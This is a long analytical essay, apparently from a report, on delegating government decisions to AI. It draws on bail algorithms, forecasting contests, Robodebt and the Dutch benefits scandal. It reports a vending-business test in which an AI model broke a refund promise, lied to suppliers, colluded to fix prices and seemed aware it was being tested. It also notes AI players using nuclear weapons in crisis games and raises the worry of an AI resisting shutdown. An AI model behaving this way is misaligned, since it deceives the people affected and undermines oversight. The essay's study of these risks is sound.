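The case for delegation also depends on why decisions fail, and some fail because people lack knowledge. From the 1950s, many doctors told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. By 1970 published studies already suggested that this increased the risk of sudden death, but nobody had combined them, and the advice persisted into the late 1980s. In 2005, Ruth Gilbert and colleagues reviewed the old evidence and estimated that an earlier review might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia. Parents and doctors wanted the same thing, and the safer position cost nothing. An AI system that read every study and found the pattern could have saved many of those children if doctors had believed it.

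Climate change is mainly a failure of cooperation. Suppose ten equal countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 3, and each cut brings every country a benefit of 1. If everyone cuts, each country gains 10 − 3 = 7. But a country's own cut costs it 3 and returns only 1, so it does better by not cutting, whatever the others do. All ten governments can understand this and still fail to cut emissions. A tariff that cost each holdout 3 would make cutting worthwhile, but someone needs the power to impose it. An AI adviser could design the tariff, but an AI ruler could enforce it only if countries had given it authority over them. Knowledge can also help indirectly, through invention. If engineers reduced the cost of a cut below 1, each country would gain from cutting even if no others did.

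Bad incentives can also corrupt the information that decision-makers rely on. An AI system that planned China's food supply in 1959 from officials' inflated harvest reports would have made the same mistake as the government. Flyvbjerg attributes cost overruns partly to honest optimism and partly to planners who understate costs to win approval. Better forecasting would help correct for the optimism, but planners would still have a reason to give the forecaster false figures unless someone could check the figures and penalize false ones.

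Other decisions go badly or drag on because people want different things. British governments have backed, dropped and revived plans for a third runway at Heathrow airport since 2003. In 2015 an official commission recommended it after nearly three years of study, estimating benefits of up to £147 billion over 60 years and the loss of 783 homes. Better forecasts could settle how many passengers would come and how loud the planes would be, but people could still disagree about how much weight to give the noise.

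Suppose a runway would be worth £1.2 billion a year to passengers and firms, and would disturb 300,000 residents. The benefits exceed the harm from noise if a year of quiet is worth less than £4,000 to each resident. Residents might be able to pay no more than £500 a year to keep the quiet, but refuse to give it up for less than £6,000. Both figures are accurate, but the runway is worth building only by the first. To choose between them, someone must decide whether residents are entitled to quiet or airlines are entitled to make noise. They must also decide how much weight to give people who don't live near the airport, including those who will live with the extra carbon dioxide in the future.

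## Whether AI decides better at comparable tasks

The Heathrow decision combined forecasts of passengers and noise with a judgement about who is entitled to what. Most direct comparisons between people and software cover only forecasts, because researchers can check those against what happened. Simple formulas have matched or beaten experts at narrow predictions since the 1950s, and the best AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters of world events. There is much less evidence about how people and AI compare on the kinds of choices governments make.

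### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as which students would fail or which parolees would reoffend. Either an expert studied the person and formed an overall impression, or a clerk put a few recorded facts into a fixed formula, a method psychologists call mechanical prediction. In all but one of the studies, the formula did about as well as the expert or better.

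William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies in 2000, mostly from medicine and psychology. On average, formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent, with little difference in the rest. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview material, so interviewing someone doesn't always help to predict what they will do.

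Much of a formula's advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated the way 29 psychologists diagnosed patients from a personality test. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Each formula weighed the scores the way one psychologist usually did, but it did so every time. Suppose an engineer's usual method of estimating flood damage has an average squared error of 100, and her inconsistency from day to day adds 50. A formula that copied her method would remove the inconsistency and reduce the error from 150 to 100.

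Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A formula predicts with 90 per cent confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his friend knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula doesn't take into account. However, experts who feel sure they have spotted such an exception are often wrong; otherwise they would have outperformed formulas in more of Grove's comparisons.

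### Bail decisions in New York

After an arrest, a New York judge may have to decide whether to hold the defendant until trial. In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared these judges with a machine learning program, using about 758,000 cases from 2008 to 2013. State law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The program estimated that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the program rated in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released missed a court date.

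A full comparison is harder because, when the program would release someone the judge jailed, nobody knows whether that person would have missed a court date. Kleinberg and his colleagues got around this by using the differences between judges, who received cases more or less at random.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten that the program rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. If eight of those ten missed court, 10 misses remain among 80 releases, compared with the strict judge's 14. The researchers can count these misses because the lenient judge released all 90. The method assumes that the two judges saw similar defendants, and that the lenient judge was no better than the strict one at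 spotting risks not recorded in the file.

In the main simulation, the program could either reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. These figures depend on the assumption that the defendants whom judges jailed would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. That could be wrong if, for example, a judge jailed someone for making a threat in court that the file does not mention.

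Judges may also have had other aims, such as preventing violence or reducing racial disparities in jailing. Kleinberg and his colleagues found that the program could also reduce both, so those aims don't explain its advantage. But they could test only aims that court data record, and the data would not show, for example, that a judge released a woman because she had three children at home.

### Judges who can ignore the advice

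The simulation assumed that courts would follow the program's recommendations. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found that this led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

In 2023 Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported on bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random which cases to overrule. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. A court that could identify those judges might let only them overrule it.

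Evidence from Dane County, Wisconsin, is less favourable to software. Researchers randomly selected the cases in which a judge would see a risk score. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2025 that seeing the scores did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. They also estimated that replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have made the decisions worse. The score was a simple points scale, whereas the New York program had learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases. A town buying software would therefore need to test that product itself rather than rely on another city's results.

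### Forecasting world events

A bail program makes the same kind of prediction thousands of times. Governments also need to forecast events that have no long record, such as the spread of a disease outbreak. Language models can now make these forecasts by reading the news and searching for similar past cases.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions covered the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been on a particular ship, among other topics. The winner's developer spent less than 150 hours on the system and a couple of thousand dollars on computing power and data. But a Cup has only about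 fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck can affect the ranking. The entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the Cup, also runs a stricter contest called FutureEval. It asks AI systems, or bots, the same questions as ten professional forecasters and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. In spring 2026, both groups answered the same 99 questions, on subjects from elections to car sales. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and those of ten leading bots into another. A score below zero means the professionals did better.

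| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The score is based on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that if the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60 per cent chance, the bots gave it about 49 per cent. A score of −0.26 is almost a tie. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The teams may still differ in skill, even though the gap between them is small. The spring data, for example, were compatible with anything from a lead of about 5 points for the professionals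 to a lead of about 2 for the bots.

ForecastBench, another test, has two sets of questions. Software generates one set from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and the other comes from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the elite forecasters that Tetlock's project identified (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it used statistics to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions.

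Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to object, but Tetlock's tournament supports its point about teams. FutureEval's professionals answer new questions each season, which avoids this problem, and the result there was also close.

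A more serious problem with ForecastBench's market questions is that the test gives forecasters the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), who writes under a pseudonym, checked how many forecasters had beaten that price. By August 2026 the test had covered 527 forecasters, and of those with enough results to judge, 442 had done worse than the price. If each of the 527 had a 5 per cent chance of appearing to beat the price by luck, about 26 would do so. After allowing for this, Dominus found no forecaster that reliably beat the price. The two that came closest were the leading AI system and the superforecasters' median.

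A market price combines the judgement of many people who risk money on being right. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, followed the market prices it was given almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994. An AI system that works this way gets much of its accuracy from human crowds, and might lose that accuracy if governments and investors stopped asking people for forecasts. The newest systems may do more of their own analysis, but ForecastBench's market scores don't measure how much.

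AI forecasters are clearly faster and cheaper than human ones. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. The forecaster estimates that AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A small town that could never afford superforecasters could buy AI forecasts instead, even if they were slightly worse.

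### Groups of AI systems

Even if one AI system can forecast as well as an expert, groups of them fail at hidden profiles, much as groups of people do. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) asked groups of AI systems to choose between three places, North Hill, East Town and West City. North Hill was the right choice, but members could see this only by sharing what they knew. For example, one knew that a river had nearly reached the level of a bridge, and another knew that a fire was blocking a supply truck.

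The researchers first checked three such tasks with people. They chose correctly 12.5 per cent of the time before discussion when each person had only some of the facts, and 60.4 per cent of the time when each had all of them. Copies of GPT-4.1 also did well when each had all the facts, but when the facts were divided among them, they mostly discussed what they all already knew and settled on the wrong answer.

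Li and his colleagues then tested 15 models on 65 tasks. When the facts were divided among a group of models, the group chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single model with all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) notes that neither a model's size nor its general reasoning ability reliably predicted how well it would pool information. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

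The town could also give all its files to one AI system, which, unlike a person, could read them in minutes. This would not reveal facts that nobody had written down, or help if the law barred two agencies' systems from sharing records.

### A million copies of one model

The jury theorem assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. Copies of a model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Their answers may still differ, because a language model normally generates text partly at random. A vote among the copies removes much of that randomness but doesn't remove the shared mistakes.

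Suppose a model interprets seven questions in ten correctly, and each copy gets those right 90 per cent of the time. It misinterprets the other three, and each copy gets those right only 20 per cent of the time. One copy is then right 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69 per cent of the time. A majority vote among a million copies is almost always right on the first seven questions and almost always wrong on the other three, so it is right 70 per cent of the time overall. If the voters were independent and each right 69 per cent of the time, a majority vote among just 101 of them would almost never be wrong.

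For numerical estimates, a formula gives the number of independent estimates that a group is worth. If *n* forecasters have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. With *r* at 0.5, ten forecasters are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a million are worth only 2.

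Using models from different companies to check each other helps less than it might seem. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen among the three wrong options at random, they would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. As models improve, a second model may therefore become less useful for catching the errors that remain.

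FutureEval shows that combining AI systems can still help. In the spring contest, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The developer of one successful bot deliberately included a model whose errors differed from the others'. But larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, far below the top ten.

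People's errors are also correlated, as Caplan's survey of voters suggests, and people and AI sometimes make the same error. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Problems that year. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works badly when a technology is changing unusually fast. If a council checked its AI system's forecast of AI progress against forecasts by human experts, the forecasts might therefore agree but all be wrong.

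### Simulated crises

Some experiments come closer to government by giving AI systems power over imaginary countries. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the results of 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each system led a nuclear power and could choose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one system used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and none surrendered in any game. One system that was cautious in open-ended games became much more aggressive under a deadline.

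These results are alarming, but they can't show that AI would handle a crisis worse than people, because no people played the same games. The systems may have treated the crisis as a contest to win, as human players might when nobody can die. A real leader would also have advisers, allies and more than a few paragraphs of information.

In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario significantly affected their choices. Those models are now old. The experts' choices also can't be treated as correct, since nobody knows which decisions would have prevented a war.

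### Shared resources

The outcome is easier to judge when a group shares a resource it can use up. In a 2024 experiment by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, five AI agents fished in a lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to that limit. If each agent caught 10 tonnes in a month, the remaining 50 would double and refill the lake. If each caught 15, the remaining 25 would double to only 50, and fishing at the same rate would empty the lake the next month. The best of the 15 models tested kept the shared resource from collapsing in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to each other.

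Language models that reason at length before answering don't necessarily cooperate more. In 2025, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested this with a game in which each player can pay into a fund that benefits everyone, or keep their money and still benefit from what others pay in. Players can also join a group whose members may pay to punish anyone who doesn't contribute. Some ordinary models cooperated well, but OpenAI's o1 reasoning models often kept their money. When students played a similar game in a 2006 experiment, most first chose the group without punishment, but by the end nearly all had moved to the group with punishment and were contributing almost all their money.

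This is a clear case of people doing better than some AI systems at a problem of government. However, the systems that did poorly were early reasoning models, and developers can train or instruct later ones to cooperate. The experiment is a reason to test for cooperation separately, because a high score in mathematics or forecasting doesn't guarantee it.

### Running a business

Bentham's Bulldog suggested that AI systems might first prove themselves by running companies. In 2025 the company Andon Labs asked language models to run a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its worst run lost money, and every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because the model misread a delivery date and never recovered.

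Running a real shop proved harder than running the simulated one, where nobody tried to talk the shopkeeper into a discount. The same year, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The system found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

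Newer models make much more money in simulated shops. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a year-long version of Andon Labs' test. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, lied to suppliers, and agreed with competing AI systems to fix prices. The model showed signs of knowing this was a simulation, so it might have acted differently with real customers. Its higher profit came partly from conduct that a town would not want in its flood planner.

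### From forecasts to choices

Governments also have more use for conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they act, than for ordinary forecasts of what will happen. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

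Even a correct answer to an "if" question can mislead. Suppose a flood wall halves a town's losses. Towns on dangerous rivers have walls and lose £4 million a year instead of £8 million, while towns on safe rivers have no walls and lose £1 million. A forecaster who knows only that a town has a wall should predict higher losses, although the wall reduces them. To advise a council, an AI system has to separate the effect of the wall from the danger that led the town to build it. The institute is testing this skill in a computer strategy game, where researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

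Long-range forecasts are harder to test, and the Cup's questions close within four months. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test. Some events may be impossible for anyone to predict. Weather forecasts become no better than chance after about 15 days, and if politics has a similar limit, a more intelligent system could not forecast beyond it.

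Even with perfect forecasts, someone would still have to choose the goals. Suppose a judge must decide whether to hold a defendant for 8 days, and the only concern is a missed court date. If society considers a missed date as bad as 20 days of unnecessary jail, the judge should hold anyone whose risk of missing court is above 8 ÷ 20, or 40 per cent. If society considers it as bad as 40 days, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. A program can estimate each defendant's risk very accurately, but it can't calculate from court records how bad a missed date is compared with a day in jail.

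AI may also be able to help with that question. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice as slightly better, more trustworthy and more thoughtful than that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist, a professional philosopher. The study is one of the few direct comparisons between people and AI on moral judgement, but it measured which advice readers liked, and readers may make the same mistakes as the AI. No experiment can score moral advice the way FutureEval scores forecasts unless people first agree on the answers.

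Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests dividing work between people and AI as American law divides it between Congress and expert agencies. Congress may delegate a task only if it states an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it must be especially clear about major questions. An AI system could research and propose a safety threshold under human guidance, and an accountable person could accept or reject it. Caputo would also have the system give its reasons and respond to comments from the public, who may have information it lacks.

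This division depends on people stating their goals well. The vending machine company asked for profit, and its AI lied about refunds. If the riverside town asked only for the largest reduction in flood damage, measured in pounds, the plan would protect the warehouses before the 300 houses.

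## What happened when governments let software decide

Governments can misstate a goal even when the software is simple. Australia's government set up the Robodebt scheme to recover overpaid benefits, but between 2015 and 2019 its software demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people without a legal basis.

### Robodebt

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and by law each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office often knew only what an employer had paid someone over a year. Robodebt divided that total evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person did not explain the difference, the program treated it as undeclared income and raised a debt.

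Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000 in all. She then stops work to study and correctly reports no income. Under simplified rules, she receives a benefit of A$400 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$200. Because she earns nothing while receiving it, she is entitled to the full amount and owes nothing. But Robodebt spreads her wages over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, and an income of that size would have reduced her benefit by 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$400, to zero. She is therefore billed for all 13 fortnights of payments, or 13 × 400 = A$5,200, plus a 10 per cent penalty.

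Deanna Amato, whose court case forced the government to admit that averaging was unlawful, had also worked for half a year and then studied. Uneven incomes like hers were normal. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the data for the official inquiry, reported on Austaxpolicy that at most about one in ten benefit recipients with earnings had a stable income throughout the year. Among young people the figure was under 3 per cent.

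The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later promised refunds and paid a further A$112 million to settle the case. Some of the 433,000 had received too much, but averaging could not show who they were or how much they owed, so nobody can calculate a precise error rate.

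Officials had plenty of warning, according to the inquiry's account reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). In 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging income might be unlawful. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. A tribunal later cancelled some of the debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method for everyone else. It kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019, after the government's chief legal adviser had said that the practice could not be defended.

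The Federal Court saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a massive "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme. The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because it did not have enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

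The software made some technical errors, such as counting the same earnings twice when an employer's name did not match. But the main problem was the rule itself, which the software applied correctly. The inquiry, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described a rigid system of business rules, which is very different from a modern AI model. People chose the rule, hid its legal problems and defended it against critics.

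Automation still made the damage much worse. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, checking with the person and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the new system sent out 20,000 letters a week. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online, although trials had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did".

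### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros in childcare benefit, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The software did not make the final decisions, although many accounts blame an algorithm.

From April 2013 to November 2019, a model at the Dutch tax service scored new and changed applications for childcare and rent benefits every month. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores and decided whether to pay. The model used the applicant's nationality as one of its indicators. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The authority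 later fined the tax service €2.7 million over its handling of nationality data, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021).

Deleting nationality from such a model may not prevent discrimination. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that a seemingly neutral fact, such as a postcode, can be a proxy for ethnicity. A government analysis in 2022 found that another of the model's indicators also had a discriminatory effect. The people it selected were often single, poor and not Dutch.

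The system was harshest in how officials and judges read the law. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year and the state pays 90 per cent. A mother receives €9,000 and owes €1,000 herself, but can prove that she paid only €800. Under a proportionate rule, she would keep 90 per cent of the €9,800 in proven costs, or €8,820, and repay €180. Officials instead demanded the whole €9,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the head of the data protection authority called the court's rulings against parents "of an unprecedented seriousness".

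Political pressure made officials stricter. After a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names, the tax service concentrated on catching organised fraud. It also misinformed the data protection authority. In July 2017 it told the authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Almost two years later, the director of the benefits department admitted that this had been wrong or incomplete.

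The Dutch government has since tried to measure the model's part in the harm. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office, reports that the model selected almost 93,000 applications and that staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of them. The staff's decisions were often too strict, so that percentage doesn't show how accurate the model was.

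The study then compared how staff treated these applicants and others they had picked for checks in other ways. Staff telephoned the applicant or someone else involved in 140 of 1,200 cases the model had selected, compared with 83 of 1,200 others. When a childcare applicant had not fully answered a letter, staff sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases the model had selected, but in only 14 of 197 others. The study found no sign that staff were harsher towards people the model had selected. However, it did not assess whether the decisions were right, and its comparison group for rent benefit proved unsuitable.

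The model selected more than 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 are recognised victims of the scandal. Most victims came to officials' attention in some other way. The model could still make the harm more unequal. Suppose it leads staff to check 10 in every 100 foreign applicants and 5 in every 100 Dutch ones, and staff wrongly stop benefits for a fifth of the people they check. Then 2 in every 100 foreign applicants wrongly lose their benefits, compared with 1 in every 100 Dutch applicants, even though staff treat everyone they check alike.

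### What each side can claim

Supporters of delegation can point out that people made the worst decisions in both countries. A capable AI system that had read Australia's social security law would probably have objected to averaging. But the government's lawyers did object, and officials left their advice out of the Cabinet proposal. Better advice would have helped only if someone had been obliged to act on it or publish it.

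Opponents can reply that the same kinds of officials would buy, instruct and defend a more advanced system. The Dutch case also casts doubt on the usual safeguard of keeping a person in charge, since staff made every final decision and still ruined families. Neither case is much evidence of how accurately modern AI would decide, because Robodebt used simple arithmetic and the Dutch model only chose whom to check.

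### Software that did better

New York City's high school admissions are a more successful example. Until 2003, the city sent pupils offers in three rounds of letters, and the process ran out of time before it had placed everyone. About 30,000 pupils a year ended up at a school they had not chosen. The economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Alvin Roth helped the city replace this with an algorithm that works as follows:

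1. Each pupil ranks schools, and the algorithm applies to her first choice.
2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. The algorithm sends each rejected pupil's application to her next choice, where she may displace someone with lower priority.
4. The places become final when there are no more applications to send.

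A pupil loses nothing by naming her real favourite first, because being rejected there does not hurt her chances at her next choice. In the algorithm's first year, the number of pupils without a school they had chosen fell to about 3,000. About 5,100 pupils appealed, including some who had got their first choice, and officials granted around half the appeals.

That was about 6 per cent of the pupils. In the Netherlands, people formally objected in about 3,700 of the 93,000 cases the model selected, or 4 per cent. A low appeal rate doesn't prove that a system works well, because people may not understand a decision or know how to challenge it. The savings are also hard to compare. New York still needed staff to run admissions and hear appeals, while refunds and legal costs wiped out Robodebt's expected savings.

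Togo used machine learning for a decision closer to the Dutch one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its government wanted to send cash to poor people but had no register of them. It worked with the charity GiveDirectly and researchers, using satellite images to find the poorest areas and mobile phone records to estimate which residents were poorest. People could apply and receive money by phone. Emily Aiken and colleagues reported in 2022 that this method wrongly excluded 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than the government's other options, which would have selected people by area. If one of those options had missed 50 of every 100 poor people, the new method would have missed about 40 to 48.

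Selecting recipients by their phone use would have excluded more people than using a complete register of households, but Togo had no such register. The program was a success compared with the government's available alternatives, although many poor people still received nothing. Someone whose phone use made her look richer than she was might also have struggled to prove the estimate wrong.

### An AI minister and an AI party leader

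In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. He said it would take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption. Diella had been helping citizens use the government's website since January. Officials credited it with issuing about 36,600 documents, but that work did not involve awarding contracts.

Diella also had less legal power than its title suggested. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person still held the office's authority. When Rama announced the appointment, the government did not explain how people would supervise the system or stop someone from manipulating it. To show that Diella had reduced corruption, the government would need to publish which tenders the system decided, how many firms competed, what the contracts cost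 and how many complaints succeeded.

Software that applies tender conditions impartially could still produce corrupt results if someone wrote those conditions to suit one company. In December 2025 Albanian prosecutors had the head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest over alleged tender-rigging. The allegations concerned officials' conduct, not Diella's decisions.

Shinji Ishimaru, the founder of the Japanese party Path to Rebirth, stepped down after it failed to win a seat in two elections in the summer of 2025. Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student, won the contest to replace him and announced that an AI would lead the party and that he would assist it. The AI would help decide matters such as how to divide the party's resources, but would not direct members' political activities. Okumura had not yet decided when or how it would start.

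Kokotajlo's Grand Vizier had power without the title, but Diella and the Japanese party's AI received titles before anyone had shown that they held much power. Their appointments are therefore weak evidence about how well AI governs.

### Lessons from administrative law

Caputo compares government agencies with AI systems because agencies often know more than the legislatures that create them and may not share the legislatures' aims. He would require a clear goal for each delegation and keep some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, under close human direction.

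An overseer can check parts of how a decision was made without being an expert in the subject. A judge may not know the safe level of a chemical in drinking water, but she can see whether the agency considered the evidence, answered objections and gave reasons. American courts also require an agency to give the reasons it acted on, not ones it made up afterwards. Caputo hopes researchers could check an AI system's reasons more thoroughly than courts can check an official's, by monitoring its written reasoning or studying its internal workings. This depends on how reliable those methods turn out to be.

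Robodebt's notices did not explain how the debts were calculated, so people could hardly tell what to challenge. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made it easier for the department to ignore them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important tribunal decisions, explaining automated systems in plain language, letting independent experts examine the systems' rules, and giving people a clear way to seek review. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions.

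*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) adds that a successful challenge should correct the rule as well as the individual result. If the riverside town's software refuses a flood-barrier grant because it misreads basement flats as upper floors, the appeals officer should pay the household, and the council should then find every other basement flat the software refused. When people successfully challenged their results, Australia's department corrected only those results.

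These safeguards still rely on people using them. Australia already had courts, a tribunal and an Ombudsman when Robodebt began. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes. A minister who wants quick savings may still not want to hear that a scheme is illegal.

Caputo says little about how to take back a delegation, but American law offers an example. For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 because it thought judges should interpret the law themselves. Most governments that delegate decisions to software will need a quicker way to take back control than waiting for a supreme court to reverse its position.

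The town could decide in advance when to suspend its grant software. Each year, an independent officer could recheck 200 refusals chosen at random, including those nobody appealed, and suspend the software if more than ten were wrong. The software would fail this test about 99 per cent of the time if 10 per cent of all its refusals were wrong, and less than 1 per cent of the time if 2 per cent were. The software's authority to decide grants could also expire every two years unless the council voted to renew it. Either rule would work only if the town still employed people who could process the grants without the software.

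## Whether a more capable decider can be trusted with control

The riverside town can suspend its grant software if it makes too many mistakes, but people might not be able to stop an AI system that set national policy and guarded its own computers. Supporters of delegation therefore need to say how much doubt about an AI system's aims people should accept.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

People often delegate to someone whose aims differ from theirs. An investor may dislike her financial adviser's fees but keep him because he invests better than she would. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that such choices depend on the agent's accuracy, its alignment, and its reach, meaning the actions it can take and the problems it will face.

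In the simplest example, the agent has the same aims as the person and differs only in knowing more. The world is in state A or state B, and she thinks each is equally likely. She must bet on one, and she wins 1 if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong, so her expected winnings from choosing alone are 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. The agent gives A an 80 per cent chance when A is true and B a 90 per cent chance when B is true. It therefore always bets on the true state, so her expected winnings from delegating are 1.

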